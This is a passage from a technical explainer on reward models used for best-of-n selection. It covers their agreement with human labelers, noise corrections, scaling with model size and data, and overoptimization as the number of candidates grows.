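Two judges with equal agreement rates can make different kinds of mistakes. The editing test from the opening section showed that the reward model undervalues improvements that shorten a summary. According to a table in the paper's appendix, the model preferred these improvements 66.0% of the time and people 76.2%, a slightly smaller gap than the main text reports. When the edits made the summary longer, the model preferred the improved version 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%, so the model's weakness is confined to improvements that remove text.

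Other tests found mistakes that few people would make. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model chose the correct version 97% of the time. But when given a post's title and the same title pasted in twice, it chose the single title only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. They also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model preferred the original summary 74.5% of the time, and the smaller one only 34.3%.

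The same experiment covers three more sets of summaries. The last column shows how often labelers agreed with a rule that always picks the longer summary.

| Summaries compared | Two labelers | Labeler and reward model | Labeler and "pick the longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| News, 6.7B supervised model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% |
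| Reddit, 6.7B model trained on the reward | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |

On the news summaries, the reward model agreed with labelers as often as they agreed with each other, even though it had learned only from Reddit summaries. But the length rule came within about four points of the reward model, so a model that favored long summaries would do fairly well on this set even if little else it learned from Reddit carried over.

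In the last row, both summaries come from a language model already trained to score highly with the reward model. Agreement between labelers and the reward model fell to about 62%. The labelers' agreement with each other fell just as far, to 60.4%, though with a standard error of 5.9 points, so the drop doesn't show that the reward model had become worse than a person. Two summaries from the same improved model are often about equally good, and people also struggle to tell which is better.

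A reward model that matches human judges on one task may not match them on another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, reward models from the publicly available Skywork-Reward-V2 family predicted users' choices only 58.8% of the time on average, even though they could read the stored facts about the user and the test used 291 pairs on which users had a strong preference. These models were missing something people cared about. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, close to the 74% rate at which users repeated their own strong preferences, so it may have had little room to improve.

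### Correcting for noise in the labels

When a labeler and a reward model disagree, either could be wrong, but raw agreement counts every disagreement as the model's error. A simple correction attributes some of these disagreements to labeler error, provided that each pair has a truly better answer and that people make mistakes independently of each other.

Let p be the chance that a labeler picks the better answer. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

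agreement between labelers = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 68.6% gives p ≈ 80%. Now let m be the reward model's accuracy. It agrees with a labeler when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between labeler and model = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

If the labelers' accuracy (p) is 80.5% and the model agrees with them on 70.8% of pairs, the model's accuracy (m) is about 84%. The model disagreed with labelers on 29% of pairs but, under these assumptions, was wrong on only about 16%.

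Correcting for labelers' mistakes greatly reduces the estimated loss. Under the bell-curve model of the previous section, the correlation between two labelers' judgments is the product of each one's correlation with true quality. Agreement of 68.6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.55 between labelers, so each labeler's correlation with true quality is the square root of 0.55, or 0.74. The reward model's correlation with a labeler is 0.61, and dividing by 0.74 gives a correlation of 0.82 with true quality. The reward model would therefore recover 82% of the available gain, compared with 74% for a labeler. Without the correction, treating one labeler's verdicts as the truth, the estimate for the reward model would be 61%. Under the bell-curve model, labelers are about 77% accurate and the reward model about 80%. These figures are slightly lower than before because the bell-curve model treats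 mistakes as more common when two answers are close in quality.

Xu and colleagues derived bounds that need weaker assumptions. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, then, given enough annotators, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. For Stiennon's labelers, that limit is 83%. The model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with any reference judge, as long as the model picks the right answer more often than the wrong one where that judge errs. Its highest such agreement is 78.0%, with researchers. To show that a model beats the average annotator, its lower bound has to exceed the annotators' upper bound. Because 78% is below 83%, the data are consistent with the reward model being better than a labeler but don't establish it.

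### Testing the correction

The assumption that mistakes are independent is a strong one, but we can check it in several ways with the agreement table. The first two predictions are close to the observed figures. If labelers are right 80.5% of the time, a labeler should agree with a group of three others 74.5% of the time, and the observed figure is 74.4%. A researcher should agree with the group about 86% of the time, and the observed figure is 84.4%.

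The check on the researchers fails. Their 77.7% agreement with labelers implies that they are right 95% of the time, so two researchers should agree on about 91% of pairs. They agreed on 73.4%, more than four standard errors lower. Starting from the researchers' agreement with each other also fails. Agreement of 73.4% implies that each researcher is 84% accurate, which makes labelers 90% accurate and the reward model 91%. Two labelers should then agree 83% of the time, but they agreed 68.6% of the time.

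No single set of accuracies fits the whole table. The model's accuracy could be 84% or 91%, depending on the starting point, but in both cases it is equal to or slightly higher than a labeler's. Part of the conflict may arise because the entries cover different pairs or different people. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

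Varying difficulty also distorts the correction. Suppose half of all pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Each labeler is right 75% of the time. Two labelers agree on every easy pair and half of the hard ones, so they also agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 85%. Real pairs vary this much. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports one pair in Stiennon's data that split 22 votes evenly and another on which all 22 went the same way.

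Judges can agree because the questions are easy as well as because they judge carefully. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for different levels of agreement. The model trained on the most contested pairs was the least accurate. The one trained on a mixture was the most accurate, beating even the one trained on the most unanimous pairs, probably because a model learns little about close calls from pairs that everybody finds obvious.

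### Mistakes that people share

Shared mistakes make labelers look more accurate than they are. If every labeler misjudges the same tenth of the pairs, they agree perfectly on that tenth, and the formula counts those judgments as correct. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same mistakes, so its accuracy is overstated too.

Ziegler's four-way choices show signs of this. If one text is truly best, each person finds it with a fixed probability, and wrong picks fall evenly on the other three, then the agreement rates imply that authors found the best text about 77% of the time in both tasks, while labelers found it 56% of the time for sentiment and 65% for summaries. An author and a labeler should then agree 47% of the time on sentiment and 53% on summaries, but they actually agreed 44% and 38% of the time. On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with an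 author, so they probably shared a standard that the authors did not hold.

That standard may have been whether a summary copied sentences from the original text. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements but not copied sentences, and a copied sentence is quick to check. After training on 60,000 of their choices, the language model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. Comparing the labelers with a second group of judges, in this case the researchers, revealed the mismatch mentioned in the opening section. Measuring only the agreement between labelers could not have revealed it, because the labelers agreed about it.

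### Differences of taste

Differences of taste have the opposite effect and make people look careless. Suppose 80% of users always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer long ones. Two users picked at random agree 68% of the time, almost as often as Stiennon's labelers, although nobody has made a mistake. The formula still gives 80%, but this is now the size of the majority. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would agree with a random user 80% of the time, which looks far better than the 68% agreement between users, but it would pick the wrong answer for every user in the minority. Users would also agree 68% of the time if they all wanted the same thing and each erred a fifth of the time, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the agreement rate alone.

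Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagreed about chatbot answers in two large datasets. Annotators favored opposite answers, with more than slight preferences involved, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of disagreements involved style, complexity or a prompt that allowed more than one reading. In one disagreement, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed style and other factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Length played a part in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

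Standard reward models barely reflected these divisions. One leading model gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called ties. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained also treated divided pairs much like agreed ones, even when the training data included every annotator's vote. They made divided pairs easier to detect by predicting a range of possible rewards for each answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly trains a model to learn an average score and a spread from several people's votes on each pair. Best-of-n still has to return one answer, so knowing the spread helps mainly when a developer can ask the user a question or learn that user's taste.

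Taste probably doesn't explain most disagreement on every task. Zhang and colleagues based their categories on a manual reading of a few hundred pairs, and the three authors who classified the reasons agreed only moderately. When Stiennon's researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose from 65–80% to about 95%. Some may have given way to a colleague, but fixed differences of taste would not disappear so easily. The participants who changed their minds within three days also can't have been expressing a stable taste each time.

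Some verdicts may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that reward modeling assumes labelers have a preference before they are asked. It describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is worded, to answers given only because the form required one. More votes would average out noise around a real preference, but they can't reveal one if the labeler had none.

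Labelers also have to weigh conflicting principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks for health advice. The better answer depends on whether accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance comes first. In two safety datasets, they found that annotators had wide freedom to set such priorities and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the annotators' choices could closely reproduce their priorities. If a developer's users would set different priorities, closely matching the annotators contributes to the loss of quality.

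### Choosing from the same candidates

How often a reward model agrees with people on pairs is only indirect evidence of how well it can replace them in best-of-n selection. A direct experiment would give people and a reward model the same candidates, let each pick a winner, and have fresh raters compare the two winners without knowing who chose which. No such experiment appears to have been published.

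The closest studies do not compare the quality of answers picked by people with the quality of answers a reward model picked from the same candidates. Ziegler's labelers chose the best of four, but nobody compared their winners with a reward model's choices from the same four. Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries that a reward model had picked from many candidates, but had no matching set picked by people. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) had differently trained reward models choose from the same eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their gains over random choice. Two other reward models judged the winners, and people did none of the choosing.

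The finding that a reward model loses no more quality than one labeler therefore depends on converting pairwise agreement into quality gains. A direct experiment could give a different result for two reasons. The best few of 64 candidates may be so alike that people can hardly tell them apart, in which case a wrong pick by either a person or the model loses little quality. But the reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring candidates, as the previous section explained, and ordinary pairs of summaries rarely include such extreme cases.

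## How model size and the amount of human data change the gap

The reward model that matched a single labeler on Reddit summaries had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. A developer with a smaller model or less data will probably lose more quality. Reward models improve with both size and data, but studies differ on which helps more, and the source of the comparisons can matter more than either.

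### Three early measurements

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. They measured how often each model predicted the labeler's choice on comparisons it had not seen. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At these rates, doubling the parameters helps about as much as tripling the comparisons. Over the full range tested, accuracy rose by about 11 points from size and 3 from data.

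*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the next OpenAI project to report such figures, found nearly the opposite. The project trained GPT-3 models to research questions with a text-based web browser and write answers with references. The final reward models learned from about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of these answers. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, while doubling the number of parameters added about 0.4, with a noisier trend. The models ranged from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, nearly eight doublings, so at that rate the largest would be only about 3 points more accurate than the smallest.

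A third estimate comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which gives a rough formula for reward models trained on comparisons of how helpful a chat assistant's answers were:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the model size adds about 0.5 points and doubling the data adds about 1.0. Doubling the data adds about twice as much as doubling the model size whatever the base.

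| Study | What people compared | Points per doubling of size | Points per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Researched answers | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Chat answers | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The estimates for data differ by no more than a factor of two, but those for size differ more than fourfold. Nakano's project had only a quarter as many comparisons as Stiennon's largest training set, so a shortage of data may have limited its larger models. Nakano's comparisons may also have been more informative. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make labels less noisy, because checking a claim against a source is easier than judging it unaided. But the projects differed in too many ways to identify what caused the discrepancy.

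The effect of each doubling in model size may vary even on one dataset. When the team behind the chat formula trained its own reward models on Stiennon's summaries, performance changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula the team tried fit the results. The 1.8 points are therefore better read as an average over Stiennon's range of model sizes than as a prediction for any particular doubling.

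### What one doubling is worth

Under the bell-curve formula, each percentage point of accuracy gained near 70% adds about 2.5 points of recovery. An accuracy gain of 1.8 points raises recovery from 59% to 63%, a gain of 1.1 adds nearly 3 points, and a gain of 0.4 adds 1.

These conversions assume that accuracy means agreement with true quality, but the studies measured agreement with labelers. If we correct for labelers' mistakes as in the previous section, a rise from 70% to 71.8% agreement would add about 6 points of recovery.

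Model size can affect the gap between a reward model and a person, as results on news summaries show. Stiennon's models were trained only on Reddit data, and two labelers agreed with each other on 66.9% of the pairs of news summaries.

| Ranker | Agreement with labelers | Share of a labeler's quality gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.3B | 62.4% | 75% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 66.5% | 98% |

The last column converts each agreement rate to a correlation and divides it by the correlation between two labelers. Replacing a labeler with the smaller model would lose a quarter of the labeler's gain, and using the larger model would lose about 2%. An error of a couple of points in any of the rates would change these shares considerably, but the difference between the models is large. The smaller model did no better than always picking the longer summary.

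Making the reward model larger did not fix every kind of mistake. The larger model beat the smaller one by about 3 points at recognizing edits that improved a summary and by about 4 points at rejecting summaries with swapped roles, but it was much worse at rejecting a title pasted in twice.

### Why the gains have to shrink

Accuracy can't keep rising by a fixed amount each time model size doubles. When labelers disagree as often as Stiennon's did, a model can agree with any one of them at most about 80% of the time. Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter model had already reached 70.8%. At 1.8 points per doubling, accuracy would reach the limit at just under 300 billion parameters, so the gains would have to slow before that size or stop there.

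The training loss has a similar limit. If labelers choose the better answer 80% of the time, the lowest average loss a model can achieve is 0.50, which it reaches by predicting exactly those odds. Random guessing gives 0.69, so increasing model size and data can lower the loss by at most 0.19.

Each gain in accuracy also buys less quality as accuracy rises. At 90%, another 1.8 points adds only 1.6 points of recovery.

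### Size and data with a gold model as judge

In their gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the proxy's size a thousandfold, up to 3 billion parameters. For each proxy, they fitted a curve to the gold score as best-of-n selection became stronger. One coefficient describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and another how strongly the curve later bends down.

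Both coefficients changed smoothly with size, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would reach, and larger proxies reached higher scores. They present the coefficients in graphs and give no single figure for the gain per doubling. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did not fit this trend and did little better than chance.

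A larger reward model may help less when the judges are human. Gao and colleagues warn that their setup can only underestimate overoptimization, and probably does so more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, and part of its advantage may have come from resembling the gold model more closely. A larger reward model doesn't come to resemble a person in the same way. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, so these proxies weren't subject to the limit that human disagreement creates.

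With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to improve beyond that. The next table gives losses averaged across proxy sizes, and a loss of 0.693 corresponds to chance.

| Training data | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
| The same 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
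| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

Training repeatedly on the same comparisons brought almost no improvement, so the gains came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Beyond 2,000 comparisons, larger proxy reward models generally improved faster as data grew. A larger model therefore helps most when the developer also has more data, and helps little when the developer has very few comparisons.

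The 2,000-comparison threshold may be specific to the models of 2022. Gao and colleagues suspected that part of the pattern was an artifact, because it contradicted other results inside OpenAI. Aouad and colleagues started from Qwen3 models, released three years later, and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain from best-of-n grew steadily over that range, about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Growth of that form makes a flat stretch at the start unlikely. It also slows gradually, so doubling the data at the top of the range added about three quarters as much as doubling it at the bottom.

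In that experiment, Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for every prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The larger datasets were therefore also more varied, so the results give little evidence of what a developer would gain by collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

### One recipe at several sizes

More recent reward models have been trained on far more data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on up to 26 million pairs. The table shows their accuracy on two tests. The human preference test is part of the PPE benchmark (Frick and colleagues, 2024) and consists of choices that users made on Chatbot Arena. *RewardBench 2* includes harder problems and requires the model to pick the best of several answers, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

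| Base model | Parameters | Human preference (PPE) | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 65.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 70.6% | 78.2% |

Accuracy on human preferences rose by about 1.4 points per doubling of model size from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, close to Stiennon's figure. The last doubling, from 4 to 8 billion parameters, added 1.1 points. The two Llama models were almost exactly as accurate as expected from the results for Qwen3 models of neighboring sizes, so the choice between these two families made little difference when the recipe was the same.

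Liu and colleagues also list results for J1, a generative judge that another team built on Llama models. On the same human preference test, J1 scored 60.3% with 8 billion parameters and 66.3% with 70 billion, a gain of about 1.9 points per doubling in model size.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found a smaller effect at larger sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on the PPE human preferences, adjusting the scores for differences in length and formatting.

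| Training data | Pairs | 7B | 72B | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 0.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 0.6 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 0.6 |

These rates resemble those in *WebGPT* and the chat formula. Most of the results are consistent with size helping a lot up to several billion parameters and less after that. J1 is an exception, perhaps because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and larger models reason better.

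Size made much more difference when one answer was objectively correct. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions across many subjects, the larger model with the RLHFlow data identified correct answers 79.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the smaller model. That is a gain of more than 3 points per doubling of model size. A larger model encodes more facts and can detect more errors, but people often choose between two correct answers on other grounds, such as tone or the amount of detail, where this helps less.

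### Small models that beat large ones

Size predicts accuracy poorly when comparing reward models trained in different ways. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 65.3% on the human preference test, while two older reward models with 70 billion parameters each scored 64.2%.

| Reward model | Parameters | Human preference (PPE) |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 8B | 59.2% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 61.0% |
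| Skywork, previous version | 8B | 62.2% |
| Skywork, previous version | 27B | 63.6% |
| INF-ORM | 70B | 64.2% |
| Skywork V2 | 0.6B | 65.3% |
| Skywork V2 | 8B | 70.6% |

Larger models score higher within both the previous Skywork pair and the V2 series. Size no longer predicts the ranking when the training data changes, whether between teams or between one team's models a year apart. Moving from the previous 8-billion-parameter Skywork model to the new one added 8.4 points, while making the new model 13 times larger added only 5.3. The base model also changed, from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3, but the newer Llama and Qwen3 models score about the same, which suggests that data explains most of the improvement.

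To build the new dataset, Liu and colleagues started with public preference pairs and had people verify a small set of them, using search engines and other tools to check facts. They trained a reward model and looked for verified pairs it got wrong. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool for each mistake, and as few as one for each pair the model got right with high confidence. Several language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered tens of millions more without human help.

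This recipe puts human work where the reward model is weakest. The final set kept 26 million of the 40 million available pairs, and people verified only a small part of those 26 million. Based on its experiments, *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the improvement to careful selection as well as quantity.

The source of the data matters even when the number of pairs and the model stay the same. Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs of replies from each of three forums, used votes to decide which reply in each pair people preferred, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set.

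| Source of the pairs | Human preference (PPE) |
|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% |
| Quora | 60.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% |

Switching from Reddit to Stack Exchange data added 7.7 points, about four times the gain from making the model ten times larger in the earlier comparison. Even Stack Exchange pairs only about mathematics predicted general preferences better than Reddit pairs did. Votes on a specialist forum may depend more on whether a reply is correct and clear, while Reddit users may also upvote replies for being funny or early.

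Some comparisons between sizes are unfair because the models receive different information. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, report that their 7-billion-parameter model, POLAR, beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. But POLAR receives a high-quality reference answer with each candidate and scores the candidate partly by how closely it matches. Dou and colleagues also tried giving the reference to the other models and reported each model's better result, but those models had not been trained to use one. The comparison doesn't apply when there is no reference answer, which is often the case in ordinary best-of-n.

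### When a lower loss doesn't mean a closer match to people

Some of the cleanest scaling results measure something other than agreement with the people a reward model is meant to replace. POLAR is an example. Before it sees any human rankings, it learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. Dou and colleagues trained five versions, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that the loss on this task followed a power law:

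loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. The fit is very close (R² = 0.989), but the exponent is small. Each doubling lowers the loss by 2.9%, and halving it would take about 12 million times as many parameters. The formula also predicts how well POLAR recognizes the source of an answer, not how well it predicts what people like. After training on human rankings, the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed about equally well on preference tests, although the larger one was more useful for training other models.

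WorldPM shows the same separation with data from real people. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and tracked their loss on three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Effect of more forum data |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic answers | Loss fell steadily at every size |
| Recognizing objectively correct answers | Loss fell on every test at 72B, on a few at 7B and on none at 1.5B |
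| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | Loss soon stopped falling, or rose, at every size |

The models kept getting better at predicting forum votes, but not at predicting the preferences of Chatbot Arena users or the trained annotators behind HelpSteer2. One reason is that the groups have different tastes. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, which some of the preference tests reward. After an adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human tests, a benefit of size that the raw scores did not show. More forum data did not help even after the adjustment, and Wang and colleagues do not settle why.

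The forum data were still useful as a first stage of training. When Wang and colleagues trained on the forum pairs before training on one of the three preference datasets, accuracy on the PPE human preferences was 0.6 to 1.9 points higher than when they skipped the forum stage. At 72 billion parameters, the gain was 1.9 points with the 7,000 pairs of HelpSteer2 and 0.8 points with the 800,000 pairs of RLHFlow. Cheap forum votes can therefore replace some of the comparisons a developer would otherwise buy, mainly when the developer has few of its own.

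More data also helped with the length bias that Stiennon's reward model had shown. Early in training, WorldPM correctly predicted 82% of the forum pairs in which people preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As data increased, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same while accuracy on the second kept rising. The models quickly learned that people usually prefer longer replies, but needed millions of pairs to learn the exceptions. A reward model trained on a small dataset can therefore have decent average accuracy and still be wrong on many of the exceptions.

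The choice of judge also affects whether a larger model appears to pick better answers. Wang and colleagues had the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models choose from 256 answers to each prompt, then scored the picks on two benchmarks that use language models as judges instead of people. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions favor concise answers, the larger model's picks scored clearly higher. On AlpacaEval, where the judge tends to favor long answers, the two models' picks scored about the same until the scores were adjusted for length.

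A reward model's loss can fall without changing which answer it ranks first. Suppose a reward model puts every pair in the right order by a margin of 1, for a loss of 0.31. Doubling all its scores lowers the loss to 0.13, but best-of-n picks the same answers. Loss is a better guide when the models are well calibrated and the test labels come from the judge who matters. Under those conditions, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss perform equally well in best-of-1000, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data.

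### Choosing between a larger model and more comparisons

Suppose a developer has 64,000 comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter reward model with accuracy near 70%. Doubling the data would cost at least $64,000 at a dollar per comparison. Based on the three early studies, it would add 1 to 1.8 points of accuracy, or 2.5 to 4.5 points of recovery. Doubling the model's size needs no new labels but roughly doubles the computation for every score. The results so far suggest it would add 0.4 to 1.9 points of accuracy, with the lower half of that range more likely at this size.

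It can also help to make the reward model larger than the model that writes the answers. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write answers, increasing the reward model's size up to 14 billion parameters kept improving the results, at least as measured by their gold model.

Published rates vary so much that developers should measure their own. They can train the same reward model on a quarter, half and all of the available comparisons to see whether accuracy is still rising with data, then repeat this with a model of another size to see whether size is limiting accuracy. The test comparisons should come from the people whose judgment the reward model will replace. Many are needed, because with 2,000 test pairs the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 1 point, as large as the gain from many of these doublings.

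If accuracy has stopped rising with data, the developer can try comparisons from better sources or more varied prompts before paying for more of the same kind. If the remaining errors are factual, a larger model is more promising, given how much size helped WorldPM on questions with correct answers.

Sampling more answers is often cheaper than using a larger reward model or collecting more human data. Under the bell-curve formula, going from 16 candidates to 32 raises the quality gain by about 17%, while improving the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 71.8% raises it by about 8%. This advantage lasts only while the reward model stays reliable on the answers it scores highest.

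## Deciding how many candidates the model should rank

The egg question shows on a small scale why more candidates can hurt. The reward model ranks C first, then A, B and D. The panel of cooks rates A at 0.9, C at 0.7, B at 0.3 and D at 0.1. Suppose these are the only four answers, and the reward model sees n of them, drawn at random.

| Answers drawn | Average rating, reward model's pick | Average rating, perfect pick | Loss |
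|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

When the model ranks three answers, the overrated C is missing a quarter of the time, and the user then gets A. With four, C always wins. The loss grows with each added answer, and going from three to four also lowers the quality of the answer the user gets.

### Rare mistakes become common

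Such a fall cannot happen under the bell-curve formula, but a few large errors are enough to cause one. In an invented example, ordinary answers follow the formula with a correlation of 0.5, but one answer in 200 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all the ordinary ones. These flawed answers are two standard deviations worse than the average ordinary answer.

| n | Chance that a flawed answer is among the candidates | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
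|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.46 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.66 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.30 |
| 2,048 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

Quality peaks at about n = 16 candidates. Beyond that, a larger n still raises the chosen answer's score but lowers its quality, a problem called overoptimization. An ordinary accuracy test would barely show this, because flawed answers appear in only 1% of pairs and lower pairwise accuracy by less than a percentage point.

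### How hard best-of-n pushes

Researchers measure the strength of the selection by KL divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving each answer a position u, the share of the model's possible answers to that prompt that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. For an answer at u to win, the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower, so the winner's position has density n·u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among winners, which gives the formula.

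| n | KL divergence | Square root, d | Chance that the pick is in the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 47% |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | 2.57 | over 99.9% |

The formula uses natural logarithms and assumes that scores never tie. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 to the divergence, so going from 64 candidates to 2,048 multiplies the number of candidates by 32 but only roughly doubles the divergence. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model. A ranker that assigned random scores would produce the same divergence, so KL measures how strong the selection is, not whether it helps.

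### A curve with a peak

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score of the chosen answers follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain over a single random answer, and α and β are the two coefficients from the previous section, for the initial rise and the later bend. The slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

where the gain is α²/(4β). Past this point quality falls, and at twice this d the whole gain is gone.

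This example uses invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and measures gains in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

| n | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 2,048 | 2.57 | 0.73 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Any n from about 29 to about 1,080 gives at least 95% of the best possible gain, so a developer who stops at 32 loses little of that gain and generates far fewer answers than one who aims for the exact peak.

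The flatness also makes the peak hard to locate. Since R/d = α − βd is linear in d, two measured gains are enough to estimate both coefficients. Gains of 0.51 at n = 4 and 0.79 at n = 64 put the peak near n = 150. If the second gain had been 0.75, the estimate would be about 80, and if it had been 0.83, about 360.

Gao and colleagues chose the law's form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. The proxy's own score kept rising, but none of the simple formulas they tried fit it well. They also compared answers written by two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a developer who switches to a larger model may not need a very different n, though two models are too few to be sure.

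Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the proxy's scores affects α by making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's. They attribute most of β to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and best-of-n will then find answers far longer than any the proxy was trained on. The peak may come earlier with human judges than with the gold model, because Gao and colleagues expect their setup to underestimate overoptimization.

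### One riddle, 30,000 answers

The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues list the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy chose as n grew for a single prompt, which asked what is full of holes but still holds water.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
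| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
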